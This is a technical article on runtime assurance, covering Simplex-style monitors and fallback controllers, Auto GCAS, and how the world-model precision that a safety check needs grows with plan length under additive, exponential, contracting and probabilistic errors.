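# Plan length and world-model precision in runtime assurance

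## What does a runtime assurance system check, and against what?

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe while it is operated by a controller that has not been fully verified. A trusted monitor tracks the machine's behaviour and overrides the unverified controller when safety requires, usually by handing control to a simpler one. The unverified controller may be a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions, which a computer has learned from experience), an AI planner, complicated flight software or a human operator. Engineers use the method in aircraft, cars, spacecraft, robot arms and walking machines. They have reinvented it so often that it has many names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists safety filtering, sandboxing, active safety and emergency braking among them.

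Engineers ordinarily verify that a controller is safe before it goes into service, but this becomes impractical as controllers grow more complex. Commercial aviation requires developers to show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and neural networks are often too complex for a proof of that strength. With runtime assurance, the proof covers the monitor and the simpler controller, so it gets no harder as the unverified controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it after every update to that controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some level of confidence in the unverified controller.

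F-16 fighters have carried a runtime assurance system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. In this system, the pilot is the unverified controller.

### Plans, models and proofs

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and its planner proposes a plan for the next minute of driving. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them. Its horizon is how far into the future it runs, in this case 60 seconds. A check also has a horizon, because it looks only a limited time ahead.

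To judge the plan before the vehicle carries it out, the system also needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI use too. The world model is a mathematical description of how the vehicle and its surroundings respond to actions. The safety specification states which outcomes count as harm. The verifier is a procedure that tries to show that, according to the model, the plan never leads to those outcomes.

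Control engineers usually describe the system by its state, a list of numbers such as position and speed. A simple world model is a rule x⁺ = F(x, u), which gives the next state x⁺ from the present state x and the action u. The specification defines a set of allowed states. For example, Hobbs and colleagues require two aircraft in formation to stay at least 30 metres apart.

Real specifications contain more than one inequality. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because of the first two, they ruled out automatic recoveries during aerial refuelling and landing. A specification that covered only collision avoidance would permit a sudden pull-up while the jet was attached to a tanker, and the manoeuvre would pass verification.

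When a verifier succeeds, it proves that if the world behaves as F describes, every state along the plan is allowed. It does not prove that the world behaves that way. A plan checked against a model of braking on a dry road may be fatal on a wet one, even if the proof contains no mistake. According to Hobbs and colleagues, real systems generally deviate from their models, and a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee.

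Two quantities therefore matter alongside the proof: model error and the safety margin. Model error is the largest gap between what the world model predicts for one moment or step and what actually happens. The safety margin is how wrong a prediction can be before a plan judged safe could cause harm. If the plan stops the vehicle one metre short of a wall, the vehicle can overshoot the predicted stopping point by half a metre without damage, but not by two metres.

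### Soundness and precision

A better model can reduce model error, but refining it can go on almost indefinitely, and Hobbs and colleagues note that a more complex model sometimes predicts less accurately than the simple one it replaced.

The other remedy is to predict a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single one. Engineers add a term w to the model for everything they cannot predict exactly, such as gusts, friction or small errors in the equations, and let w take any value within a bounded set W. In continuous time, the model is ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Such a model is sound if its range includes every outcome that can occur, however wide that range is.

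Soundness is enough to make a guarantee true. Let R₀ be a set of states that certainly contains the vehicle's true starting state. Let R₁ contain every state that the model allows after the plan's first action from anywhere in R₀, let R₂ contain every state that it allows after the second action from anywhere in R₁, and so on to the end of the plan. These are the reachable sets. Because the model is sound, each action takes the true state from one set into the next. So if none of the sets contains a harmful state, the vehicle cannot reach one during the plan. This holds however large the sets are, so software can enclose each set in a bigger and simpler shape, such as a box, when the exact shape is too hard to compute.

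Size decides whether the guarantee is of any use. A vehicle with speed v and constant braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s, with true braking of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. Consider three models of the brakes:

- The first fixes the braking at 5.5 m/s² and predicts a stop in 36.4 metres. It is precise and unsound. A plan that starts braking 38 metres from a wall passes the check, and the vehicle hits the wall.
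- The second allows anything from 4 to 6 m/s², so that the stop may take between 33 and 50 metres. It is sound. The verifier rejects every plan that starts braking less than 50 metres from the wall, although the real vehicle could have waited for another ten.
- The third allows anything from 0 to 10 m/s². It is sound too, but since it includes the case of no braking at all, the verifier rejects every plan that relies on the brakes.

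Rejecting good plans can also reduce safety, because pilots may turn off a system that does so. During the development of Auto GCAS, a pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision in prospect, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A vague model produces such false alarms.

Soundness is also a claim about the world, so someone has to defend it. Hobbs and colleagues say that a model with such a range will in general describe reality accurately "when designed correctly". If the designers leave ice out of W, for example, the theorem does not apply to an icy road. A wider W is easier to defend, but fewer plans can be certified against it.

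### Safe now and safe from now on

A system can satisfy its specification now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the allowed states from the smaller set of states from which the system, under a given controller, will remain in allowed states for all time. If a vehicle's brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², it is in the smaller set when v² is no greater than 10 times its distance from the wall in metres, where v is its speed in m/s. At ten metres, a vehicle moving faster than 10 m/s will hit the wall however the driver brakes.

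A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. Which states are recoverable depends on what that controller can do, so worn brakes, for example, shrink the set. Predicting the system's behavior over unlimited time would be impractical, but the prediction can stop once the system reaches a safe invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves under a given controller. For a car, the states of rest at a safe spot form such a set, so a prediction of a few seconds that ends with the car parked there covers everything afterwards. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers use safe circling patterns instead.

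A classic runtime assurance system has three parts, as Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. The advanced controller runs the system under normal conditions and is designed for performance. The fallback controller, which they call the baseline controller, is simpler, and engineers certify in advance that it keeps the system within a safe region. The switch, which they call the "decision module", must also be certified in advance. It monitors the state and hands control to the fallback if the system is in danger of leaving the safe region within the next update period.

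### The origin of Simplex

This three-part design is called the Simplex architecture, and it began as a way to replace software in industrial plants that cannot stop. Lui Sha and others developed it in the early 1990s for feedback control and radar systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

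The standard protection of the time was to run copies of the same software on several computers and use the output that most of them produced. Sha and colleagues saw that this prevents safe, effective upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the system ignores their output and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. The group's solution was to allow two controllers to give different outputs as long as each meets the stated requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep an airline passenger alive. They demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. They invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it was running and to put in any bugs they liked. By the group's account, the changes could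 improve the balancing but could not make it worse.

The same report defines a safety margin as the shortest distance between the states where a system normally operates and the states where damage occurs. The margin in the braking example is also this kind of distance, and an error would have to use it up before anyone was harmed.

By 1998, Seto, Krogh and colleagues had applied the design to thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing (*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*). The best-known statement of the design is Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a 2008 dissertation supervised by Sha, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw summarises the article's technique as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

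Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program and have a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified routine that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item. If the fast program finishes on time, the system makes a quick pass through the list to check that the items are in order. If it is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

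Physical control lacks such a simple test, because often nobody can tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. Sha's switch instead accepts a command if the resulting state would still lie within the region the simple controller can stabilise, and rejects it otherwise. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

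Simplex guards against faulty software, not physical failures such as a broken actuator or a damaged wing. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change the system's dynamics, so a fallback designed for the healthy machine may not work for the damaged one. Like the vehicle's plan, the fallback depends on the machine behaving as its model predicts.

### Many short checks in place of one long one

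At each check, a runtime assurance system lets the advanced controller continue only if the controlled system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. It does not certify the whole plan. The world model has to be right about the brief interval between checks and about the fallback's manoeuvre from there to a safe resting state. It can be wrong about the rest of the plan, because each later part must pass a later check before it is carried out. However, the fallback must be able to bring the controlled system to safety at every moment.

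Auto GCAS projects a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, rather than forecasting what the pilot will do for the rest of the flight. It takes over when the projected path meets the terrain plus a buffer. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

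The arithmetic is simpler for the vehicle from the start of the section than for a diving jet. The vehicle drives on a straight, level road, and any obstacle ahead is stationary. Its numbers are as follows.

| Quantity | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, at 20 m/s | 60 s | 1,200 m |
| Interval between checks by the switch | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Fallback: braking at 5 m/s² to a stop | 4 s | 40 m |
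| Safety margin | – | 1 m |

Stopping takes 20/5 = 4 seconds and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. At each of the plan's 600 checks, the switch has to look ahead over one interval at full speed and then a complete stop, which together take 4.1 seconds and cover 42 metres. The predicted stopping point may be wrong by up to one metre, or about 2.4 per cent of that distance. If a verifier certified the whole minute in advance with the same one-metre margin, its error would have to be less than 0.1 per cent of the distance covered, and smaller still where early errors enlarge later ones.

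## How fast must precision grow with the length of a plan?

How accurate a world model must be depends on what happens to errors after they enter the prediction. Some errors only add up, some grow by themselves, and others die away. If errors die away, a plan for an hour needs no better model than a plan for ten seconds.

For the vehicle from the previous section, we can calculate the largest model error δ that keeps the true position within a margin m of the predicted one over a horizon T. The margin is 1 metre, and the horizon is 60 seconds for the whole plan or 4.1 seconds for a single check. We assume the worst case, in which every error has size δ and pushes in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, so they need a different calculation.

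### Errors that add up

Suppose the world model leaves out a small constant acceleration δ, perhaps from a headwind. After a time t the vehicle's speed differs from the prediction by δt. The position error is the sum of all those speed differences, which comes to δt²/2. To keep it within m until the end of the plan, the model needs

δ ≤ 2m/T².

The acceleration error can be at most 0.12 m/s² for the 4.1-second check and 0.00056 m/s² for the one-minute plan, which is smaller by a factor of (60/4.1)², or about 214. If the engineers believe that the road is level, the short check still holds on a road that falls 12 metres per kilometre, but the one-minute plan fails on a road that falls 6 centimetres per kilometre.

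The power of the horizon T depends on how many times an error is integrated to give position. A constant speed error δ is integrated once, so it produces a position error of δT, and the tolerable speed error shrinks only as 1/T. An unmodelled acceleration that increases steadily produces a position error that grows as T³.

Inertial navigation follows the same arithmetic. An inertial navigation device has no outside reference. It adds up its measured acceleration once to get speed and again to get position. *An introduction to inertial navigation* (Woodman, 2007) reports 500 one-minute recordings from a small, stationary motion sensor. By the end of the minute, the computed position had drifted by an average of 153 metres. The accelerometers' bias wandered by about 0.0003 m/s², which would cause an error of only half a metre in that time. Almost all of the drift came from gyroscope noise,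 which caused small errors in the computed tilt of the sensor, so part of gravity was counted as horizontal acceleration. A tilt error of 0.05 degrees adds 0.0086 m/s², which causes a position error of 15 metres in a minute. Woodman concluded that small sensors of that time could not hold a position to within a metre for more than a minute.

### Errors that feed on themselves

Reversing a car with a trailer is a harder problem. If the trailer is slightly out of line, the car pushes it further out of line, and the further it has turned, the faster it turns. At 2 m/s, with four metres between the hitch and the trailer's axle, a small misalignment grows at a rate of half its size per second unless the driver corrects it.

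Let E be the gap between the true state and the predicted one. Two things widen it. The model gets the rate of change wrong by up to δ. In addition, the true and the predicted system are by now in different states, so even the same law of motion moves them at different rates. Let L be the largest possible ratio between that difference in rates and the difference in states. Mathematicians call L the Lipschitz constant, and its unit here is "per second". Then

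E′ ≤ LE + δ,

where E′ is the rate at which the gap widens. Multiplying by e^(−Lt) and rearranging shows that the quantity E·e^(−Lt) grows at a rate of at most δe^(−Lt). If the gap is zero at the start, adding this up from 0 to T gives

E(T) ≤ (δ/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

This is a form of the Grönwall inequality, which Thomas Hakon Grönwall proved in 1919. Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use it to bound how far a fallback manoeuvre can stray from its predicted path. For a plan with margin m, it follows that a model is accurate enough if

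δ ≤ mL/(e^(LT) − 1).

A similar rule applies to a model that advances in steps. If each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error of up to δ, the gap after n steps is at most δ(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1), or nδ when a is 1.

If L = 0.5 per second and the state is a position, δ is an error in speed. The model may be wrong by up to 0.074 m/s over 4.1 seconds, but only by 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ m/s over 60 seconds, which is less than the width of an atom per half hour.

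These numbers are easier to compare in bits, where each additional bit of precision halves the permitted error. The factor e^(LT) doubles every 1.4 seconds, so each further second of horizon requires L/ln 2, or 0.72, more bits. At this rate of error growth, certifying the whole minute takes about 40 more bits than certifying 4.1 seconds, compared with under 8 more for the unmodelled headwind. Extending the plan from one minute to two adds another 43 bits at this rate and 2 in the headwind case. Chaotic systems such as the weather are the extreme case of this growth, with errors growing exponentially almost wherever the system goes.

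### Errors that fade

Now give the vehicle a controller that measures its distance from the planned path and steers it back, closing the gap at a rate λ. The inequality becomes E′ ≤ −λE + δ, and the same calculation gives

E(T) ≤ (δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)).

The right-hand side never exceeds δ/λ, however long the plan, so a model error of δ ≤ λm is small enough for every T. With λ = 0.5 per second and a margin of one metre, the model may be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s, whether the plan lasts a minute or a year. When the vehicle is one metre off its path, the controller closes the gap at 0.5 m/s, which just cancels the error pushing the vehicle away. The tendency of nearby trajectories to move closer together is called contraction.

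Contraction depends on corrections based on measurements that the vehicle makes as it drives, so a fixed list of throttle and steering commands does not provide it. The verifier therefore has to predict the vehicle and its controller together. Contraction also depends on the steering and brakes staying within their limits, because beyond those limits a larger gap no longer produces a larger correction.

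| What happens to an error | Sufficient precision | At 4.1 s | At 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmodelled acceleration adds up | δ ≤ 2m/T² | 0.12 m/s² | 0.00056 m/s² |
| It grows at L = 0.5 per second | δ ≤ mL/(e^(LT) − 1) | 0.074 m/s | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ m/s |
| It fades at λ = 0.5 per second | δ ≤ λm | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

### Is the exponential demand real?

The Grönwall inequality gives a precision that is certainly sufficient. Whether a cruder model would also do depends on the system.

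The formula's limit on δ cannot be relaxed for a system that obeys x′ = Lx. Suppose the model is x′ = Lx, while the world follows x′ = Lx + δ from the same starting point. The gap E between them then obeys E′ = LE + δ, whereas in the general case E′ is at most LE + δ. At time T the gap is exactly (δ/L)(e^(LT) − 1), so any δ above the limit puts the system outside its margin. The reversing trailer behaves like this as long as the misalignment is small and nobody corrects it.

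For the vehicle in the headwind, the same inequality is far stricter than necessary. The vehicle's state is its position and speed, and a difference of 1 m/s in speed changes the rate of change of position by 1 m/s, so L is 1 per second. Over 60 seconds the Grönwall formula then permits an error of only about 10⁻²⁶, although the direct calculation showed that 0.00056 m/s² is small enough. L is the fastest rate at which any error could grow at any instant, and the formula treats the error as if it grew at that rate for the whole minute. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) warn that a bound of this type can be too conservative over long horizons.

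L is also never negative, so a bound built on it cannot reflect contraction. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) replaces L with a bound c on the system's logarithmic norm, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate and is negative when they draw together. For a constant limit on the model error, the gap is then at most (δ/c)(e^(cT) − 1), which covers both growth and contraction and is usually tighter. So when a calculation requires impossible precision, engineers have reason to check whether the system amplifies errors that fast or the bound is just loose.

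Software can also reduce δ while the vehicle is driving. If a steady headwind keeps pushing the vehicle behind its predicted position, the software can estimate the push and add it to the model. Van Wijk and colleagues do this in simulations of a simple moving mass and a small drone. Their bound includes a second term for how fast the disturbance can change, because even a perfect estimate of the present wind becomes inaccurate as the wind changes. Suppose the estimate of the vehicle's unmodelled acceleration is exact at the start, but that acceleration can change by up to j every second. The position error can still reach jT³/6. With a one-metre margin, j may be 0.087 m/s³ over 4.1 seconds but only 0.000028 m/s³ over a minute, so an estimator helps short predictions far more than long ones.

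### Errors in the starting state

These figures assume that the prediction starts from the true state, but sensors measure that state with some error. In the headwind case, starting errors of p in position and s in speed bring the total position error to p + sT + δT²/2, which has to stay within the margin m. A speed error of 0.01 m/s uses up 4 centimetres of the margin over 4.1 seconds and 60 centimetres over a minute.

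When errors grow at rate L, the starting error contributes E(0)e^(LT) to the bound on the gap. Even with a flawless model, the vehicle's starting position would have to be known to within 13 centimetres for the short check and to within 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres for the full plan. Under contraction, the starting error instead shrinks as e^(−λT). At any moment the bound on the gap is a weighted average of the starting error and δ/λ, so if both are below m, the gap stays below m.

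Frequent measurement makes the exponential case much easier to handle. The measurements must replace knowledge of the system's state as fast as it is lost. As *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (2016) recounts, Liberzon and Mitra characterised the smallest number of bits per second that an estimator must receive to keep track of a system. They introduced a measure of this rate, called estimation entropy, and bounded it from above using the state's dimension and a Lipschitz constant. *State Estimation of Continuous-time Dynamical Systems with Uncertain Inputs with Bounded Variation* (2020) proves that, for systems with uncertain inputs, an estimator with a fixed bit rate needs a rate at least as high as the entropy.

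For x′ = Lx, keeping an error from growing takes L/ln 2 bits of information per second, the same 0.72 as before. A vehicle that keeps measuring can collect these bits as it moves, and even a crude sensor delivers them far faster than needed. If a verifier certifies the whole minute in advance, the vehicle needs all 43 bits before it moves.

### Reachable sets that swell

A sound model represents uncertainty by the size of its reachable sets. Suppose the engineers can guarantee only that the unmodelled acceleration is below 0.05 m/s² in either direction. The reachable set of positions then extends 1 metre to either side of the nominal prediction after 6.3 seconds, and 90 metres after a minute. If the plan leaves one metre between the vehicle and a wall, the verifier must reject it when the horizon is longer than 6.3 seconds, because the set then reaches the wall, even though the vehicle may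 be in no danger. With a long enough horizon, the set includes some hazard under any plan, so the verifier rejects every plan.

Solving the formulas for the horizon shows how much a more accurate model extends it. In the headwind case, the longest horizon that passes is √(2m/δ), so a tenfold improvement in model accuracy extends it from 6.3 to 20 seconds. Where errors grow at L = 0.5 per second, the longest horizon is (1/L)·ln(1 + mL/δ). A model error of 0.05 m/s then allows 4.8 seconds, a tenfold improvement allows 9.2, and each further tenfold improvement adds only about 4.6. With contraction at 0.5 per second, an error of 0.05 m/s produces a set that never extends more than 10 centimetres to either side.

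Contraction would solve the problem if the vehicle were alone on the road, but the vehicle's controller can correct only its own motion. If the model predicts that a cyclist will ride straight on and the cyclist turns left, nothing pulls the cyclist back towards the prediction. A plan may include a rule for reacting, but the verifier then has to show that the rule works for everything the cyclist might do. People on the road do make way for each other, which is a kind of feedback, but a sound model must not rely on it unless someone can guarantee it.

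Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s². After one second, its centre may be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch. The stretch grows to 20 metres after two seconds and 84 metres after 4.1 seconds. After a minute, it is more than two kilometres long, even if the car cannot exceed 40 m/s.

Engineers use traffic rules to shrink these sets. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how software computes all the space the other car could occupy, then removes the parts it could reach only by breaking a rule, such as a ban on overtaking. The smaller set is sound only if the other driver obeys the rules. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that uses such sets to check driving decisions made by a large language model, therefore guarantees freedom from collisions only for behaviour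 consistent with the assumed traffic rules and modelling assumptions.

In *FloCOS*, Dong, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of large prediction sets on driving. They placed a simulated vehicle in 1,000 recorded traffic scenes and gave its planner predictions from each of nine methods. Sets derived from traffic rules covered on average 5 times the area that the other car occupied over a one-second horizon, and 8.6 times over two seconds. With these sets, the vehicle completed only 3.1 per cent of its interactions. With Dong and colleagues' own method, which learns compact sets from data, the sets covered 3.1 times the occupied area over two seconds, and the vehicle completed 85.6 per cent of its interactions.

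The comparison does not cleanly measure what is lost by requiring soundness, because neither method was sound. Over two seconds, the learned sets failed to contain the other car in 0.7 per cent of scenes. The rule-based sets, as adapted by Dong and colleagues, failed in 16.7 per cent despite their size. The comparison is also limited because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not make way, as real drivers might. A third method completed 85.2 per cent of interactions although its sets missed the other car in 30 per cent of scenes, so getting through traffic does not prove that a vehicle's predictions are trustworthy.

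Small predicted sets tend to be less reliable later in the horizon. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) reports a simulation in which software inferred another vehicle's behaviour from its recent movements and predicted the space it would occupy over the next ten steps. The sets were right every time for the first two steps and 77 per cent of the time for the tenth. Most errors occurred while the other vehicle was changing manoeuvres. The paper does not treat these errors as critical, because the software makes a new prediction at every step and can correct the later ones before they matter. This is a reasonable defence of short checks, but it does not apply to a plan certified only once for its whole length.

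### Swelling from the verifier itself

Part of the growth can come from the verifier. It encloses the reachable sets in simple shapes that include some extra space, and this excess can accumulate from step to step, as the survey *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) notes. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

Suppose the true reachable set is a square that rotates by 45 degrees at every step without changing size, and the software can store only upright boxes. After the first step, the software has to enclose the tilted square in a box 1.41 times as wide. At each later step, it rotates that whole box, including the corners that lie outside the true square, and encloses the result in a new upright box. After eight steps, the true square is back in its original position, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. *RAZeR* (2026), a study of how to simplify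 such sets, shows the same effect in software that reduces the set to a very simple shape after each step.

More computation can remove much of this excess. The method in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) retries with a smaller time step whenever a set fails the safety check. According to *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), analysing a system with a neural-network controller one step at a time typically adds uncertainty at each step. Analysing several steps together gives tighter results but is hard to scale. A third approach splits the set of starting states into small boxes and follows each separately. In one example from *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), horizons of up to 2 seconds needed at most 10 boxes and less than a third of a second of computing, while a 4-second horizon needed 56 boxes and 20 seconds.

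Simulating many runs does not avoid the difficulty either. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara et al., 2026) proves a lower bound for every method that estimates the reachable set only from the end points of independent runs. In systems whose trajectories spread apart, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the horizon.

Computation also cannot shrink the true reachable set. If a gust that the model rightly allows for could carry the vehicle into the wall, even a verifier with unlimited computing power has to reject the plan. Only a better model, a wider margin, stronger feedback or a shorter horizon would let the plan pass.

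## How does the requirement change when the world model deals in probabilities?

The gust that forces the verifier to reject a plan may be too rare to worry about. A probabilistic world model assigns a probability to each possible next state, and the specification then limits the probability of harm instead of forbidding harm outright.

The verifier can calculate the collision probability only in the model, so the engineers also need to know how far the true probability can exceed the calculated one. Let η be the largest excess they can accept. If the specification allows a collision probability of 0.003 and the model gives 0.002, then η is 0.001. η replaces the one-metre safety margin used so far.

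### Why the error grows no faster than the number of steps

With a probabilistic world model, the error is the difference between the model's distribution for the next state and the true one. Total variation distance measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Let ε be the largest such distance over every state and action that the plan may involve. If the true probability that a wheel slips in the next tenth of a second is 0.03 and the model's is 0.01, then ε is at least 0.02.

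To see how these errors combine, take two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.6. The total variation distance between them is 0.1. A computer can simulate both with a single random number between 0 and 1. The first coin shows heads if the number is below 0.5, and the second if it is below 0.6. Each coin then has its correct probability, and the two disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens one time in ten. Mathematicians call such a joint simulation a coupling. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) restates the result that any two distributions have a coupling in which the outcomes differ with probability equal to the total variation distance.

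Now start the real vehicle and a simulated copy in the same state, let both follow the same plan, and couple their random outcomes at every step. While the two are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. If they stay together, either both hit the wall or neither does. The probability of a collision, or of any other event during those steps, can therefore differ between world and model by at most the chance that the two part:

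|P(event) − P̂(event)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a bound of this kind for Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the present one, and showed that it is tight. For example, if the brakes fail with probability ε at every step and the model sets that probability to zero, the model's error over H steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

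The gap stays below η if ε ≤ η/H. With ten steps per second and η = 0.001, this gives the following numbers for the vehicle.

| | One check (4.1 s) | Whole plan (60 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, H | 41 | 600 |
| Sufficient ε | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Observations needed, about 1/ε² | 1.7 billion | 360 billion |

The last row assumes that someone estimates a probability by counting how often an event occurs. The typical error of such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the data needed grow with H². For a single action in a single state, at ten observations per second, the check would need about five years of data and the plan more than 1,100 years. The plan needs 214 times as much data as the check, the same factor that separated their tolerances in the headwind case. Showing that a failure is rare takes less data. If about 3/ε trials pass without a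 failure, its probability is below ε with 95 per cent confidence, which for the plan means 1.8 million trials. These figures cover one check, and the risks of 600 successive checks must be calculated separately.

### What the linear bound leaves out

The bound holds even for the reversing trailer, whose errors grow exponentially, because the coupling argument depends only on whether the simulated copy has separated from the real vehicle, not on how far apart they drift afterwards. But total variation distance is a very strict measure of error. If nothing is random and the model's predicted position is off by one millimetre, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so their distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

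The distance is small only where randomness spreads the outcomes enough for them to overlap. Suppose random disturbances shift the vehicle's position at each step with a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the model's prediction is also off by a constant amount. For ε to be as low as 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, that offset must be below 0.04 micrometres per step.

For an offset like this, the Hε bound is stricter than necessary. The random disturbances make a small steady error hard to detect, so the distance between the distributions of whole paths grows with √H instead of H. An offset of one micrometre is then small enough for the 600 steps, about 24 times what the Hε bound allows. The Hε bound is exact for rare failures, but engineers dealing with a different kind of error have reason to look for a better one.

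Feedback can keep the prediction error from growing with the horizon. Suppose the controller steers the vehicle back so well that the next-state distributions from any two states are at most ρ apart, with ρ below 1. If the gap between the true and predicted distributions is D at one step, it is at most ρD + ε at the next, so it never exceeds ε/(1 − ρ). This bound does not depend on the horizon, as under contraction, and it is enough if the engineers want to know only where the vehicle will be after a minute. The horizon still matters for collisions, because a collision at any moment counts and later steering cannot undo it.

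### The simulation lemma

A related result in reinforcement learning, where software learns to act from rewards, is called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved it for a Markov decision process, a system with N states, a choice of actions in each, and probabilities for what follows. If a program has learned every transition probability and every reward to within about (e/(NTG))², then the return (the total or average reward) that it predicts for a policy over T steps is right to within e, where G is the largest return possible over T steps.

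The square comes from rare transitions. An error of α hardly matters in a probability of 0.5, but it triples a probability of α/2. Kearns and Singh therefore treated transitions with a probability below √α separately. The probability that a policy takes one of them during T steps is at most √α·NT. For all other transitions, the relative error is at most √α. Both contributions depend on √α, so halving the error in the return requires a model four times as accurate. The number of visits the program must make to each state grows with the inverse square of α, and so with the fourth power of the horizon.

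Later versions of the lemma avoid this square by measuring the error over the whole next-state distribution. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives one for a fixed horizon. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are correct, the predicted total over H steps is off by at most εH(H − 1)/2, where ε is the one-step error in total variation distance. After t steps, the distribution of states may be off by as much as tε, so the next expected reward may be too, and these errors add up over the H rewards. Keeping the error in the total reward within a fixed limit therefore requires precision that grows with H², compared with only H for a collision probability.

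For crude models, this bound is larger than any error that could occur. With ε = 0.01 and 600 steps, it allows an error of 1,797 in a total that cannot exceed 600. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the overlap between the two distributions. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap remains after each step, which lowers the bound to 500. They also constructed a pair of two-state systems whose error exactly equals their bound, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

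Papers differ by a factor of two in how they measure distance. Lobel and Parr sum the absolute differences between the probabilities of all outcomes, which gives 0.2 for the two coins, twice their total variation distance. An engineer who mistakes a limit on that sum for a limit on total variation distance accepts a model with twice the intended error. The constants in the lemma also vary. Many versions discount future rewards by a factor γ per step. Among these, *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) multiplies the total variation distance by 2γ/(1 − γ)², whereas the version Lobel and Parr start from, converted to total variation distance, has a constant of γ/(1 − γ)².

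### Dividing a continuous state space into cells

A vehicle can have infinitely many positions and speeds, so a verifier cannot calculate a collision probability state by state. One solution is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as a single state. *FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) describes software that does this. It picks one point in each cell and calculates the probability of moving from that point into every other cell, producing a finite Markov chain that standard verification software can analyse.

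The error arises because a single point represents each whole cell. For one step it is at most E = h·d·V, where h measures how fast the next-state probabilities change with the present state, d is the diameter of the largest cell, and V is the volume of the state space. Over N steps the bound is EN. This growth is linear, as before, but here engineers can reduce the error by computing more. To extend the horizon from 41 steps to 600 at the same total error, they need cells 14.6 times narrower. That means 214 times as many cells if the state consists of position and speed, and about 46,000 times as many if it consists of four numbers. The software can save some of this work by refining only the cells where the error is large.

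Much of this error is harmless, however. Suppose the chance of moving from a cell in the middle of the lane to the next cell on the left is 0.3 from one point in the cell and 0.5 from another. If the vehicle is equally safe in either cell, this uncertainty has no effect on the collision probability. Yet a bound that adds 0.2 at every step reaches 1 after five steps and is then uninformative.

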